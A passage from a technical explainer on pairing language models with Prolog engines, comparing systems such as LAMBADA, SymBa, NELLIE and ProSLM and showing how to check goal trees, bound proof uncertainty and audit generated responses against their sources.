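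In the checking arrangement, the model answers first. If it writes "You are a member and may borrow two books", a second call to the model turns this into queries such as `member(ana)`, `may_borrow(ana)` and `loan_limit(ana, 2)`. The first two get a tree each. The last one fails, either because the limit isn't two or because the program contains nothing about limits. *ProSLM* (Vakharia, Kufeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses both arrangements for questions about a university campus. *LogicTrack* (2026) applies logic solvers to the steps of a model's reasoning.

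In the translating arrangement, the engine's output is the answer, so the tree supports the answer itself. The model may write the whole program from a problem's text, or only a query to an existing knowledge base, as in Gann and Gertz's system. *PrologMCP* (2026) offers Prolog as a tool that a model can call, including a function that returns the tree. If the model then rewords the tool's output for the user, the system is in effect gathering context again, and the tree no longer covers everything the user reads.

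When the language model fills gaps in the knowledge base, the tree also supports the answer, but the model has written part of the tree. This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to write a complete knowledge base in advance. However, its trees are the easiest to overrate, since they look the same as trees from the other arrangements.

### Who does which step

Three systems from 2022 to 2024 divide the work between the language model and a program in different ways. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) has the model carry out every step of backward chaining under the control of an ordinary program. *Symbolic Backward Chaining for Structured Natural Language Reasoning* (Lee and Hwang, 2024) moves most of those steps to a solver, in a system called SymBa. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2024) uses a Prolog engine but gives it English sentences to reason about. Their accuracy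 figures come from models that are well out of date, but the designs are still the main options.

| | LAMBADA | SymBa | NELLIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the search | Program | Solver | Prolog engine |
| Source of the rules | Text supplied with the problem | The model's translation of that text | The model's own proposals |
| Matching a rule to a goal | Model's judgement | Unification | Classifiers' judgement |
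| Accepting a leaf | The model judges that a supplied fact implies it | The syntax is valid and the statement unifies with the goal | Classifiers judge that a sentence on file implies it |

### Backward chaining by prompt

LAMBADA takes facts, rules and a goal, all in English, and returns "proved", "disproved" or "unknown". The program searches depth-first up to a depth limit and tries shorter rules first. It uses the language model for four tasks, each with its own prompt. Fact Check picks the most relevant fact and judges whether it proves or disproves the goal. Rule Selection finds the rules whose conclusions match the goal, Goal Decomposition turns a rule's conditions into subgoals, and Sign Agreement checks whether exactly one of the goal and the rule's conclusion is negated.

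Suppose the goal is "Ben may borrow" and the library's rules are in English. No fact proves or disproves the goal, so the model selects the borrowing rule and produces the subgoals "Ben is a member" and "Ben is not suspended". A fact proves the first. For the second, the model selects the 30-day rule and judges that "Ben has a book 45 days overdue" satisfies its condition. The rule's conclusion, that Ben is suspended, contradicts the subgoal, so the program marks the subgoal as disproved.

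The borrowing rule therefore fails, and LAMBADA returns "unknown" because no rule bars suspended people from borrowing. It also returns "unknown" for Ana because it doesn't use negation as failure, so the lack of an overdue record proves nothing about her.

Kazemi and colleagues tested LAMBADA with PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, on ProofWriter, a set of synthetic puzzles made of facts and rules. On the hardest puzzles, which need up to five steps, LAMBADA's accuracy was 44% higher in relative terms than that of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They also read the proofs behind 50 correct chain-of-thought answers. Only 28% of these proofs were correct, and 48% contained facts or rules the model had made up, while LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct.

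LAMBADA's least accurate module was Rule Selection, which does what unification does in Prolog, and nothing symbolic checks the model's choice. LAMBADA also has no way to pass a value from one subgoal to the next, as Lee and Hwang point out. It therefore can't handle most questions about family relations, such as whether Abe is Bart's grandfather, or any arithmetic. The 30-day rule worked above only because its English version has a single condition. In the Prolog version, the engine has to carry the number of days from `overdue(P, Days)` to `Days > 30`.

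### A solver that calls for missing statements

SymBa passes values correctly because a solver does the chaining. It starts with an empty database and the relevant text. The goal `may_borrow(ben)` fails at once, so the solver calls the model. One prompt has the model search the text for a fact or rule that might prove the goal, and another has it translate what it found into a logic program statement. The solver checks that the syntax is valid and that the head unifies with the goal. If both checks pass, it adds the statement to the database and tries the goal again.

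With GPT-4 Turbo, SymBa scored 79.8% on ProofWriter, against 69.7% for LAMBADA. It also scored 84.3% on CLUTRR, a set of stories about family relations, and 63.8% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. LAMBADA could not be used on either. For 300 ProofWriter problems, SymBa cost $27 and took a little over an hour, LAMBADA cost $222 and took 24 hours, and plain chain-of-thought cost $8.

Removing the unification check lowered accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on ProofWriter and 8.7 on CLUTRR. But the check only compares the new statement with the goal, not with the text. If the model writes the fact `may_borrow(ben).`, the statement passes, and the goal tree for Ben has only one node.

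One of Lee and Hwang's experiments shows a milder form of this. Their search prompts include examples in which the model should find nothing. Removing these examples raised accuracy on GSM8k by 4.1 points, but the model often gave the answer directly instead of a derivation. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the version with the worse explanations.

Negation causes a different problem. To prove `\+ suspended(ben)`, the solver first tries to prove `suspended(ben)`. The database has no rule for this, so the solver calls the model. If the model overlooks the 30-day rule in the text, the attempt fails, the negation succeeds, and the library lends to Ben. The 30-day rule has variables, and in a separate test of the search step on ProofWriter, Lee and Hwang found that it retrieved only about 51% of the rules with variables, compared with about 92% of the rules about particular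 things. So a `\+` leaf in a SymBa tree depends on the assumptions that the text is complete and that the model found everything relevant in it.

### Proofs from a file of sentences

In NELLIE, every goal is an English sentence. The Prolog program consists of three general rules, which in simplified form are:

```
prove(H) :- retrieve(H, F), entails(F, H).
prove(H) :- generate(H, F1, F2), entails([F1, F2], H),
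            prove(F1), prove(F2).
prove(H) :- retrieve(H, F1), generate(H, F1, F2),
            entails([F1, F2], H), prove(F2).
```

`retrieve` searches a collection of about 9,000 science facts for relevant sentences, and `generate` calls a language model to write sentences that would together imply H. The condition `entails` runs classifiers trained to judge whether one text implies another. The first rule proves a sentence directly from the collection. The second splits it into two sentences and tries to prove both, and the third takes one of the two from the collection. Every complete branch ends in a sentence from the collection or the question, so the model can't supply its own facts as leaves.

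In ordinary Prolog, "flu" and "influenza" don't unify. *NLProlog* (2019) used weak unification, a looser kind of matching based on numerical representations of sentences. NELLIE adapts this idea by scoring each match by a classifier's confidence that one sentence implies the other. It discards a generated pair if the confidence in the implication, or in either sentence, is below 0.5. A proof's score is the lowest score of any of its steps. For a multiple-choice question, NELLIE turns each option into a sentence, searches for up to three minutes for proofs of each, and chooses the option with the best proof.

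On two sets of school science questions, NELLIE answered 71.4% correctly. Entailer, an earlier system that stops when its model rates a statement as true, got 48.7% and 45.2% with a model of the same size. Weir and colleagues inspected 50 of the trees behind NELLIE's correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 had an incomplete step.

NELLIE also finds proofs of false statements. In one case it proved that sound can only travel through solids, from the sentences "solids are made of matter" and "sound travels only through matter". Both sentences are true, so checking the leaves wouldn't reveal the mistake, which is in the inference step.

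### Why these trees are weaker

If every step follows by unification from rules that people wrote, a short program can check the tree. At each node, it looks up the rule, fills in the values and compares the symbols. If the tree passes, the answer follows from the knowledge base, as long as the records are complete wherever the proof uses `\+` (negation as failure). Whoever is responsible for the knowledge base has already accepted everything in the tree except the query.

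A SymBa tree passes the same mechanical check, but the check shows only that the answer follows from statements the language model wrote to complete a proof. A librarian writes the 30-day rule without knowing whose loan it will decide, whereas SymBa's model starts with the goal `suspended(ben)` and looks for something that would prove it, so it may misstate the text to make the proof work. Readers can at least compare each statement with the text it is supposed to come from.

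A step that rests on a classifier's judgement is harder to check, because the reader has to assess the argument and not just the premises. The score doesn't help much. Suppose step i is correct with probability pᵢ, and the classifier's confidences are accurate estimates of these probabilities. Then, for a tree with n steps,

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all n steps are correct) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

NELLIE's score for a proof is the minimum of its step scores, which is the upper limit on the probability that every step is correct. Six steps at 0.9 each give a score of 0.9, but the probability that all six are correct is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 if the errors are independent, and it could be as low as 0.4 if they are not. The minimum is a reasonable way to rank proofs, but showing it to users as the chance that the proof is sound would be misleading.

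Searching longer can make NELLIE more likely to accept a bad inference. Each call to its generator produces about 100 candidate pairs of sentences. If the classifiers wrongly accepted just 1% of bad pairs, independently of each other, the chance of accepting at least one of 100 bad pairs would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Many accepted pairs would not lead to a complete proof, because NELLIE still has to prove both sentences. With unification, by contrast, no amount of searching produces a false conclusion from true rules and facts.

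A developer can make the weak points visible by recording the source of each node and storing each judgement as an explicit rule. The sound example then contains a rule, marked as the model's, that sound can only travel through solids if solids are made of matter and sound travels only through matter. The tree becomes a valid derivation from a list of premises, and a reader can review the ones the model added. *Full Automation of Goal-driven LLM Dialog Threads with And-Or Recursors* (2023) describes an early system that allows this by saving the model's expansions of goals into subgoals as Prolog clauses, which a reader can then examine separately.

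### Developments in 2025 and 2026

One line of work keeps the solver and has the model supply information missing from a text. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an exercise in which children read that an arctic fox's coat turns white in winter and must decide whether this is because white absorbs the sun. A solver can't answer because the text omits the fact that white surfaces reflect light.

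The ARGOS system works forwards. The solver lists what the premises already imply, and the model writes a new rule that starts from one or two of those statements. ARGOS adds the rule if the same model rates it above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, for both common sense and relevance. This threshold is low, and the model is rating its own rule. In each round where the solver can't settle the question, the model also answers it five times. ARGOS accepts only a unanimous vote in the first round, but accepts smaller majorities later. An answer that comes from a vote has no proof, so an interface built on ARGOS would have to show the user whether each answer was proved or voted on.

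ARGOS assumes that people agree about common sense. A later system by some of the same researchers, PACS, drops this assumption. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, use the example of whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when the invitation doesn't mention gifts. Sensible people could disagree without making any error of logic. The paper therefore defines the probability of a conclusion c, given the premises S, as the share of people whose beliefs, added to S, imply c. PACS estimates it by having a model produce K sets of beliefs L₁, …, L_K:

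estimated probability = (1/K) × (number of sets Lₖ for which S and Lₖ together imply c).

The answer is the one that most of the sets support, so a single tree from PACS is one possible person's argument. If 60% of the sets support bringing a gift, an explanation should give that figure and show a tree from each side. The figure is only the model's estimate of what people believe, since no people were surveyed.

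Other researchers have dropped the solver. In *From Hypothesis to Premises*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) have the model translate only the sentences it can translate confidently and then reason backwards from the conclusion. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, this method averaged 94.3% on five sets of logic problems, against 80.9% for Logic-LM, which translates everything for a solver. Even plain chain-of-thought usually did better than Logic-LM with this model, probably because a better reasoner gains little from a solver but still suffers from translation errors. Without a solver, however, the model's reasoning is ordinary generated text, even if some of it is in logical notation, and it doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from the premises.

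It is less clear that a language model should reason backwards at all. Li and colleagues found that backward reasoning beat forward reasoning by 5.7 points on average in their system. *LogicTree* (2025) found that LAMBADA, a backward method, produced less accurate proofs than two forward methods. It attributes this to models making fewer mistakes on individual forward steps and to LAMBADA needing more steps. When Kazemi and colleagues simply prompted a model to write its chain of thought backwards, the proofs got worse. The classical argument for backward chaining is that it reduces search, but that doesn't mean the steps are easier for a language model.

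Long proofs are still a good reason to use an engine. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, all eight models did well on shallow programs, but most were close to guessing beyond a depth of ten. The best, GPT-5.5, fell to 67% at depth 20. SWI-Prolog takes half a second on the largest programs. The models' reasons were also unreliable. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times, but its reasoning summary named the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. Newer models will probably manage longer proofs, but they would have to become very reliable before their account of a proof was as good as the engine's record.

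### Choosing an arrangement

For decisions under written rules, such as who may borrow, it is usually best for people to write and check the knowledge base and for the model only to translate each question into a query. The range of questions needs to be fairly narrow so that the developer can list the possible queries and test how the model handles different wordings. The interface can show the query in template English ("May Ana borrow?") so that the user notices a misunderstanding. If the questions are simple enough, a grammar-based parser can replace the model, as in *LP-LM* (2025). A parser is more predictable but will reject or misread wordings that its grammar doesn't cover.

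Having the language model write the whole program suits problems that state all their premises, but the model must translate well. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 by running its translations through solvers and counting the correct answers. It got 96% right on ordering puzzles with explicit logic, 74% on FOLIO, a dataset with human-written sentences, and 43% on questions from the American law school admission test. Current models should do better, but the gap between explicit and implicit logic probably remains. A developer should measure it on the texts the system will translate.

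Gathering context is better when the user wants advice that goes beyond the rules. If Ben asks what to do about his overdue book, a useful response would mention the suspension and then suggest renewing the book or talking to a librarian. The knowledge base has to be reliable about the suspension but needn't cover the suggestions. The tree should appear next to the statement about the suspension, because if it appeared below the whole response, it would seem to support the suggestions too.

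Checking makes sense if a chatbot already exists and its owner wants to keep its free-form answers. Checking requires a knowledge base that covers most of what the chatbot is likely to claim. Otherwise the logic program can't prove most statements, and users will soon learn to ignore its verdicts.

Filling gaps suits subjects where nobody can write the rules in advance and someone will review what the model adds. It would be a poor basis for refusing Ben a loan, but the library could use it while building its knowledge base. Whenever a query fails for lack of a rule, the model proposes one from the lending policy, and a librarian corrects or approves it before it enters the knowledge base. The next time the question comes up, the engine can answer it by unification alone.

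## Checking an answer against its goal tree

If a goal tree is a correct derivation of a goal G from a program P, then P entails G (written P ⊨ G), meaning that G is true in any situation where all the rules and facts in P are true. The tree shows only this entailment. Before relying on the response, someone also has to check whether P is true and whether the sentence on the user's screen means the same as G.

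### What a correct tree guarantees

*Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*, by Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues, defines exactly when a tree is correct. The definition covers Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog whose statements contain no nested expressions, and leaves out negation. The root of the tree must be G. Every leaf must be a recorded fact, and every other node, together with its children, must be a copy of some rule with constants in place of the variables.

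The proof of Ben's suspension is a convenient test:

```
suspended(ben)
├── overdue(ben, 45)     fact
└── 45 > 30              computed
```

The root and its two children match the 30-day rule with P = ben and Days = 45, and `overdue(ben, 45)` is a recorded fact. The definition doesn't cover arithmetic, so a checker for the library program would also have to do the comparison itself.

If all the rules and facts are true, the root of a valid tree is true too. The leaves are true because they are facts. A node whose children are all true is also true, because a true rule leads from them to it. Repeating this step from the leaves upwards shows that the root is true.

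Tantow and colleagues turned the definition into a checking program and proved, in the proof-checking language Lean, that the program accepts exactly the valid trees. If a bug in any engine produces a faulty tree, the checker will reject it. Trees can get very large because they repeat the proof of a subgoal each time it comes up, so the checker also accepts a graph in which each statement appears only once. It then has to check that the graph has no loops, because in a loop a statement like "Ben is suspended" could be used to prove itself.

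This kind of formal checking can make a conclusion look better supported than it is. *A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) connects Datalog and Lean more closely by turning each query into a theorem, whose proof Lean checks. But the rules and facts become axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If the loan desk recorded the 45 days under the wrong name, Lean would still accept the theorem that Ben is suspended.

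Ana's tree has nothing below the leaf `\+ suspended(ana)`, so a checker has to repeat the failed search for a proof of `suspended(ana)` or use the longer proof that s(CASP) produces. Either way, the conclusion follows from the program's Clark completion, not from the program as written.

### From the goal to the sentence

Suppose the engine has proved G, and the response contains a sentence S. We can conclude that S is true if all of the following hold:

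- S means the same as G, or claims less.
- Every rule and fact that the tree uses is true.
- The engine is sound, meaning that it derives only what follows from the program, or an independent checker has accepted the tree.
- For each negated goal, the records contain everything relevant, and the goal's variables had values when the engine ran its search.

The engine can't determine what S means. It treats names such as `suspended` as arbitrary symbols and would build the same tree if the developer had written `x17` throughout. The people who wrote the rules give these names their meaning. Any translation between English and their vocabulary needs its own tests, such as translating G back into English and comparing the result with S.

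A rule can be false as a sentence even if the program usually gives the right answers. Suppose the library charges 5 euros for a reservation but lets students reserve for free, and a programmer writes this:

```
fee(P, 0) :- student(P), !.
fee(P, 5).
student(ana).
```

Read as a sentence, `fee(P, 5)` means that everybody pays 5 euros. If someone uses the query `fee(ana, X)` to find out what Ana pays, the cut (`!`) stops Prolog before it gets to that line, and the answer is 0. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells Ana she has to pay 5 euros, and a checking system turns this into the query `fee(ana, 5)`. The rule for students doesn't unify with the query, because 0 is not 5, so Prolog never reaches the cut. It goes on to `fee(P, 5)` and confirms the chatbot's wrong answer.

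The tree for `fee(ana, 5)` is a correct derivation from a false premise. Drabent (2019), in *The Prolog Debugger and Declarative Programming*, calls this technique a red cut and warns that it can give unexpected results for certain queries. Checking systems are especially prone to this because they run queries with all the values filled in, which the programmer may never have tried. Writing the general case as `fee(P, 5) :- member(P), \+ student(P).` fixes this, and a librarian could agree with the new rule as a statement of policy.

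The engine itself can also be unsound. Most Prolog systems skip a part of unification called the occurs check, and Drabent notes that they can therefore return answers that don't follow from the program. Here is a program with a single fact, which means that everybody is younger than their parent:

```
younger(X, parent(X)).
```

The query `younger(Y, Y)` tests whether anybody is younger than themselves. It matches the fact only if Y equals `parent(Y)`, which is impossible for any finite expression. The occurs check would reject the match because Y appears inside `parent(Y)`, but without the check, Prolog answers yes.

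The SICStus manual describes the omission as deliberate. Skipping the check lets the engine give a variable a value in the same short time for any expression, because it doesn't have to look through the whole expression. The library program is safe because it contains no nested expressions. For programs that do, SWI-Prolog has a setting that turns the check on.

### How much doubt the premises add

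Suppose that a tree uses six rules and facts, and that each is 98% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all six are right is

0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886.

If the errors are not independent, G is at least 88% likely to be true, by the lower limit used earlier for NELLIE's proofs (1 − 6 × 0.02 = 0.88). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) states the general result that the uncertainty of a valid conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

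Doubt about the translation adds to the sum in the same way. If there is a 5% chance that S doesn't mean G, the guaranteed minimum for S falls to 83%.

Errors in premises that the tree doesn't use don't affect the proof. A knowledge base of 1,000 statements, each 98% likely to be right, contains about 20 errors on average, but a proof that uses six of them still has at least an 88% chance that all its premises are right. Negated goals are an exception because they depend on no relevant record being missing from the knowledge base.

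The probability that G is true can be much higher than the probability that all its premises are true, because a false premise can still lead to a true conclusion. If the record lists Ben's book as 45 days overdue but it is really 40, he is still suspended.

He may also be suspended for a second reason, such as an unpaid fine. Each of the two proofs then needs one rule and one record. If each of these four premises is 98% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one proof has no wrong premise is 1 − (1 − 0.98²)² ≈ 0.998. In the worst case, the two proofs always go wrong together and the chance is 0.96, the same as for a single proof. This could happen if a clerk entered both the loan and the fine under the wrong name and a programmer copied both rules from an old policy.

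If G turns out to be false, the tree can help find the mistake. The method is called declarative diagnosis and goes back to work by Ehud Shapiro in 1983. *Correctness and completeness of logic programs* (2014) describes how the user starts at the root and judges whether each of its children is correct. If one is wrong, the user moves to that child and checks its children in the same way. If a wrong node's children are all correct, the rule that connects them to it must be wrong, at least for this case.

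Suppose Ben turns out not to be suspended. If he returned the book last week, the search ends at the outdated fact `overdue(ben, 45)`. If the book is 45 days overdue but Ben is housebound and the library never suspends housebound readers, the search ends at the 30-day rule, which lacks an exception. The method can't determine how to correct the rule, since there may be several ways.

Drabent found that no current Prolog system included a tool for declarative diagnosis. The method also needs a wrong answer to start from, so it won't reveal that Ben's book is 40 days late instead of 45. Someone has to check that fact against the shelf or the loan slip.

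### ProSLM's responses, sentence by sentence

ProSLM, the question-answering system that Vakharia and colleagues built for the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) campus, is a good test case because the paper prints several responses next to their goal trees. The system uses GPT-3.5 for translation and for writing the responses, and SWI-Prolog as the engine. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but several of the problems are in the rules, so a better model wouldn't fix them.

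One user asks whether the pool is busy. GPT-3.5 turns this into a query about the pool's status at 11:00 on a Monday, and the engine proves it as follows:

```
status(pool, 1100, monday, [p_weather])
├── isOpen(pool, 1100, monday)
│   ├── openingHours(pool, monday, 0900, 1900)
│   ├── 1100 > 0900
│   └── 1100 < 1900
└── outdoor(pool)
```

The tree shows that the pool is open and outdoors, so its status depends on the weather under the rule at the root. The result `p_weather` is a placeholder that the system replaces with the current weather after it finishes the proof.

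The response begins by stating that the weather is sunny. This comes from the weather data source, and the tree would have been the same in the rain. The response then suggests that the pool "may be busy" because students will want to cool off. No rule in the tree connects sunshine with crowds, and no fact concerns the number of swimmers, so GPT-3.5 must have added the connection. The guess is reasonable, but it is about exactly what the user asked. The last sentence advises the user to check before going, which is sensible but also has no node in the tree. The response leaves out that the pool is open, which the engine did prove.

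In the next example, Priyesh asks for a place to study. The goal is `study_place(priyesh, [quiet, wifi])`, and its only condition is that Priyesh is a student. Vakharia and colleagues explain the result as a requirement: a student's study place should be quiet and have wifi. The response, however, recommends the McHenry Library and describes it as a quiet place with wifi. The tree doesn't mention any library. McHenry does appear in an example in the translation prompt, but the engine neither chose it nor checked it against the two requirements. A rule that did both would look like this:

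```
study_place(X, Place) :-
    student(X), library(Place), quiet(Place), has_wifi(Place).
```

If the program contained the right facts, the query would return a place, and the tree would have a leaf for each claim the response makes about that place.

Priyesh also asks, "Can I drop classes?" The response is yes, with a deadline of 29 January for this quarter and a petition process after that. The tree is short:

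```
drop_classes(priyesh, 01, ['29', 'jan'])
├── quarter(winter, 01, 03)
├── 01 ≥ 01
└── 01 ≤ 03
```

The rule checks only that the month lies in the winter quarter, which runs from January to March. The deadline is part of the rule's conclusion, and no condition compares it with today's date. If Priyesh asked in March, the query would succeed again and return the same deadline, which would have passed more than a month earlier. The rule doesn't check that Priyesh is enrolled, either. Vakharia and colleagues write that the tree "clearly shows the reasoning", and here it is clear enough for a reader to see that the rule is missing a condition.

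The deadline may have been wrong as well. UCSC originally set the deadline for the winter quarter of 2024 at 29 January, but extended it to 1 February after an outage of the enrolment system (UCSC, 2024). The ProSLM paper doesn't give the year of its example, but it came out in September 2024, so the fact probably comes from the original calendar. In that case, a student who asked on 30 January would have received a valid tree with the wrong deadline.

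The sentence about petitions has no matching node in the goal tree. It was partly right, because under the revised calendar UCSC let undergraduates withdraw from a class by petition from 2 to 20 February. After that, they could do so only in an emergency, so the sentence would have misled a student in March.

ProSLM does best on the question of where Priyesh should eat today. The tree contains a preference for Thai food, the fact that 13:00 is lunchtime, and the fact that Stevenson serves Thai food at lunch on Mondays. These support the response's first sentence, "You should dine at Stevenson." But the response omits the Thai food, which is the reason for the recommendation. It adds that Stevenson College has a dining hall, a cafe and a market, but the tree supports no part of that description. UCSC Dining's *Locations and hours*, which is more recent, lists a dining hall and a coffee house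 with Stevenson in their names but no such market, so the market may be an invention.

### What "False" means in a fact check

In the paper's example of the checking arrangement, ChatGPT states that UCSC has three dining halls and names them. GPT-3.5 turns this into four queries, one for the number of halls and one for each name. The paper's overview diagram marks the number as "True", along with the halls at College Nine/Ten and Crown/Merrill. The remaining query, `dining_hall(cowell_stevenson)`, gets the result "False".

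The user sees ChatGPT's text again with the word "FALSE" in front of it.

"False" here means "not proved". Vakharia and colleagues acknowledge that either the sentence is false or the knowledge base is incomplete. The engine may also have run out of time or memory, which Shahin mentions as a reason an engine can fail to build a tree. Or the translation may have produced a query that doesn't match how the knowledge base records the fact.

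The hall almost certainly exists. UCSC's *Cowell/Stevenson Dining Hall, cafes now open* (2019) announced its reopening five years before the paper, and it is one of five dining halls on UCSC Dining's recent list. The knowledge base also seems to include it, because the query about lunch returned `stevenson` as a place to eat. The most likely explanation is a mismatch of names, since `stevenson` and `cowell_stevenson` are different constants in Prolog and don't unify. But the paper doesn't print the knowledge base, which may instead lack a `dining_hall` fact for Stevenson.

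The overall verdict may still be right, for a different reason. If UCSC had five dining halls in March 2024, when ChatGPT gave its answer, then "three" was wrong. The diagram marks it as true, but the paper's results section marks it as false. The number of halls in use has varied with closures and renovations, so it is hard to be sure what it was then.

Such mismatches are probably common. The translation prompt requires goals that are "as generic as possible" but, as printed, doesn't list the names in the knowledge base, so the model has to generate them without that information. Names also change. UCSC's *Your guide to dining on campus in 2023* already uses "College Nine/John R. Lewis" for the College Nine/Ten hall, and a query based on the new name would probably fail. Gann and Gertz make a related criticism of ProSLM, that queries fitting both the user's intention and the available rules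 and facts get harder to write as a knowledge base grows.

A developer can prevent many of these failures by listing the permitted names in the prompt and keeping a table that maps alternative names to permitted ones, so that `cowell_stevenson` becomes `stevenson` before the query runs. If a query contains a name that is in neither the list nor the table, the system should report an unknown name instead of a failed check.

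The check should also have three verdicts. A claim is "proved" if it has a tree, "refuted" if its opposite has one, such as the tree s(CASP) builds for `not may_borrow(ben)`, and "not proved" otherwise. This would also correct the paper's overstated claim that every fact check comes with a goal tree. The failed query about Cowell/Stevenson has none, although it is the one a user would most want explained.

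Combining the results into a single label makes errors more likely. ProSLM counts a response as true only if the engine proves every claim in it. Suppose, for illustration, that the engine can prove 90% of true claims and that its failures are independent. A response consisting of four true claims would then pass with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so about a third of such responses would get the label "FALSE". Showing a verdict beside each claim would be better.

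### What Vakharia and colleagues claim

The four responses that Vakharia and colleagues print, about the pool, studying, dropping classes and lunch, contain nine sentences. The trees fully support one of them, the advice to eat at Stevenson, and partly support another, the one with the January deadline. These examples don't support the paper's conclusion that the context from the engine makes the language model's response "trustworthy and explainable".

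The paper lists two limitations: an incomplete knowledge base will lead to inaccurate answers, and the system did not yet return its goal trees. A user of that version would have read that McHenry is a quiet library with wifi but could not have seen that the tree didn't mention it.

The paper presents demonstrations but does not measure accuracy. For comparison, it prints ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. ChatGPT had no information about the campus, and it answered "Where can I study?" with a list of types of university and online courses. ProSLM's responses are clearly more useful, but much of the improvement could come from giving the model local facts, which a developer could do without Prolog.

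Vakharia and colleagues plan to display the trees and let users correct the knowledge base in ordinary language when they notice a mistake. This could catch errors like the outdated deadline. However, each correction becomes a premise for later answers, so if a student mistakenly enters a deadline in March, the next tree will validly derive the wrong date.

### A procedure for auditing a response

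The same audit works for any system that produces both a response and a goal tree:

1. Split the response into claims that could be true or false separately. "You can drop classes, but the deadline is 29 January" contains two. Words such as "because" and "only" add claims of their own.
2. For each claim, look for a node that supports it. A general claim may instead match a rule, and a "because" may match the connection between a node and its children.
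3. Test each match by asking whether the claim could be false while everything in the tree remained true. If it could, the match fails. The pool could be empty on a sunny Monday without any change to its tree.
4. Mark every claim without a match as unsupported. It may still be true, but its support has to come from somewhere else.
5. Check that the rules and facts behind the matched claims are true, and that the response hasn't left out a condition the reader needs, such as the lack of an overdue record in Ana's case.

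Suppose the library's chatbot writes to Ben: "You can't borrow at the moment because you have a book that is 45 days overdue. We suspend all members whose books are more than 30 days late. Once you return it, you can borrow again." With the s(CASP) tree for `not may_borrow(ben)`, the audit gives this:

| Claim | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ben can't borrow | The root, `not may_borrow(ben)` | Supported |
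| He has a book 45 days overdue | The leaf `overdue(ben, 45)` | Supported |
| The overdue book is a reason for the refusal | The path from that leaf through `suspended(ben)` to the root | Supported |
| The library suspends all members whose books are more than 30 days late | The 30-day rule | Supported |
| Ben can borrow again once he returns the book | None | Unsupported |

If the chatbot had written "only because", the claim about the reason would have failed the test in step 3, since a tree with one proof doesn't rule out other reasons. A language model can do the splitting and matching when there are too many responses for people to read, but people should check a sample of its work, because a claim that the model misses during splitting never gets checked.

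The unsupported claim matters most to Ben, and the engine can test it. The developer removes `overdue(ben, 45)` from a copy of the program and runs `may_borrow(ben)` again. If the query succeeds, the new tree supports the claim, provided the library's records are complete. If the query fails, as it would with an unpaid fine on file, the chatbot has to correct the claim.

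## Checking the rules and facts against their source

Checking that the rules are true is harder when a language model wrote them. A librarian who reads the 30-day rule can compare it with the library's policy. But in a system that turns passages of text into Prolog, a rule may decide a case before anyone has read it. The link from the rule to its passage shows which text the model had in its prompt, but not whether the rule means the same as the text.

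### A rule that its source does not contain

Gann and Gertz print a complete module of this kind. It concerns Married Couple's Allowance, a British tax reduction for couples with a partner born before 6 April 1935. The source passage is a single sentence with two conditions: you don't claim Marriage Allowance (a different and smaller tax reduction), and you or your partner were born before that date. If both hold, you "may be able to claim". From this the language model wrote the following rules, given here with shorter names:

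```
eligible      :- claims_ma(false), born_early(true).
not_eligible  :- claims_ma(true) ; born_early(false).
could_claim   :- eligible.
can_not_claim :- not_eligible.
```

The user supplies the values of `claims_ma` and `born_early` by answering two questions.

The first rule drops the word "may". The source sentence leaves room for further conditions, but the module treats these two as sufficient. The second rule isn't in the source, which has the form "if A and B, then perhaps E". The module adds "if not A or not B, then not E", which wouldn't follow even without the "perhaps". The model was following the prompt, which includes the line "Make sure for all rules to add the negated scenario". The prompt also requires conditions that exactly match the source, and no module could satisfy both instructions for this sentence.

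The British government's website, GOV.UK, gives the real conditions on its page *Married Couple's Allowance*. A couple can claim if they are married or in a civil partnership, live together, and include someone born before 6 April 1935. Couples who live apart for certain reasons, such as residential care, work or prison, can still claim. The module's passage doesn't mention marriage, probably because somebody separated it from its heading when cutting up a web page. GOV.UK's *Income Tax rates and Personal Allowances* has a nearly identical sentence under the heading "If you're married or in a civil partnership", but the model received only the sentence.

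Suppose Rosa and Tom have lived together for years without marrying, and Tom was born in 1934. Rosa asks whether she could claim. She tells the system that neither of them claims Marriage Allowance and that one of them was born before the date, and the engine builds this tree:

```
could_claim
└── eligible
    ├── claims_ma(false)      Rosa's answer
    └── born_early(true)      Rosa's answer
```

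Every step matches a rule and both leaves are true, but the answer is wrong because Rosa and Tom aren't married. Following the source link wouldn't help Rosa much, since the linked sentence contains exactly the two conditions in the tree. The system's follow-up questions don't help either, because they cover only the conditions already in the module.

The added rule causes the opposite mistake. For a married couple who live together and claim Marriage Allowance, one of them born in 1934, the module proves `can_not_claim`. But according to *Marriage Allowance*, such a couple might do better to apply for Married Couple's Allowance instead, although they can't have both at once. Marriage Allowance saves a couple at most £252 a year. According to the overview page of *Married Couple's Allowance*, the other allowance could save them between £436 and £1,127.

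For couples with a partner born before the date, the possible cases are these:

| Married or civil partners | Living together, or apart for an accepted reason | Claims Marriage Allowance | Module's answer | GOV.UK's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in place of Marriage Allowance |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
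| No | Either | No | Yes | No |

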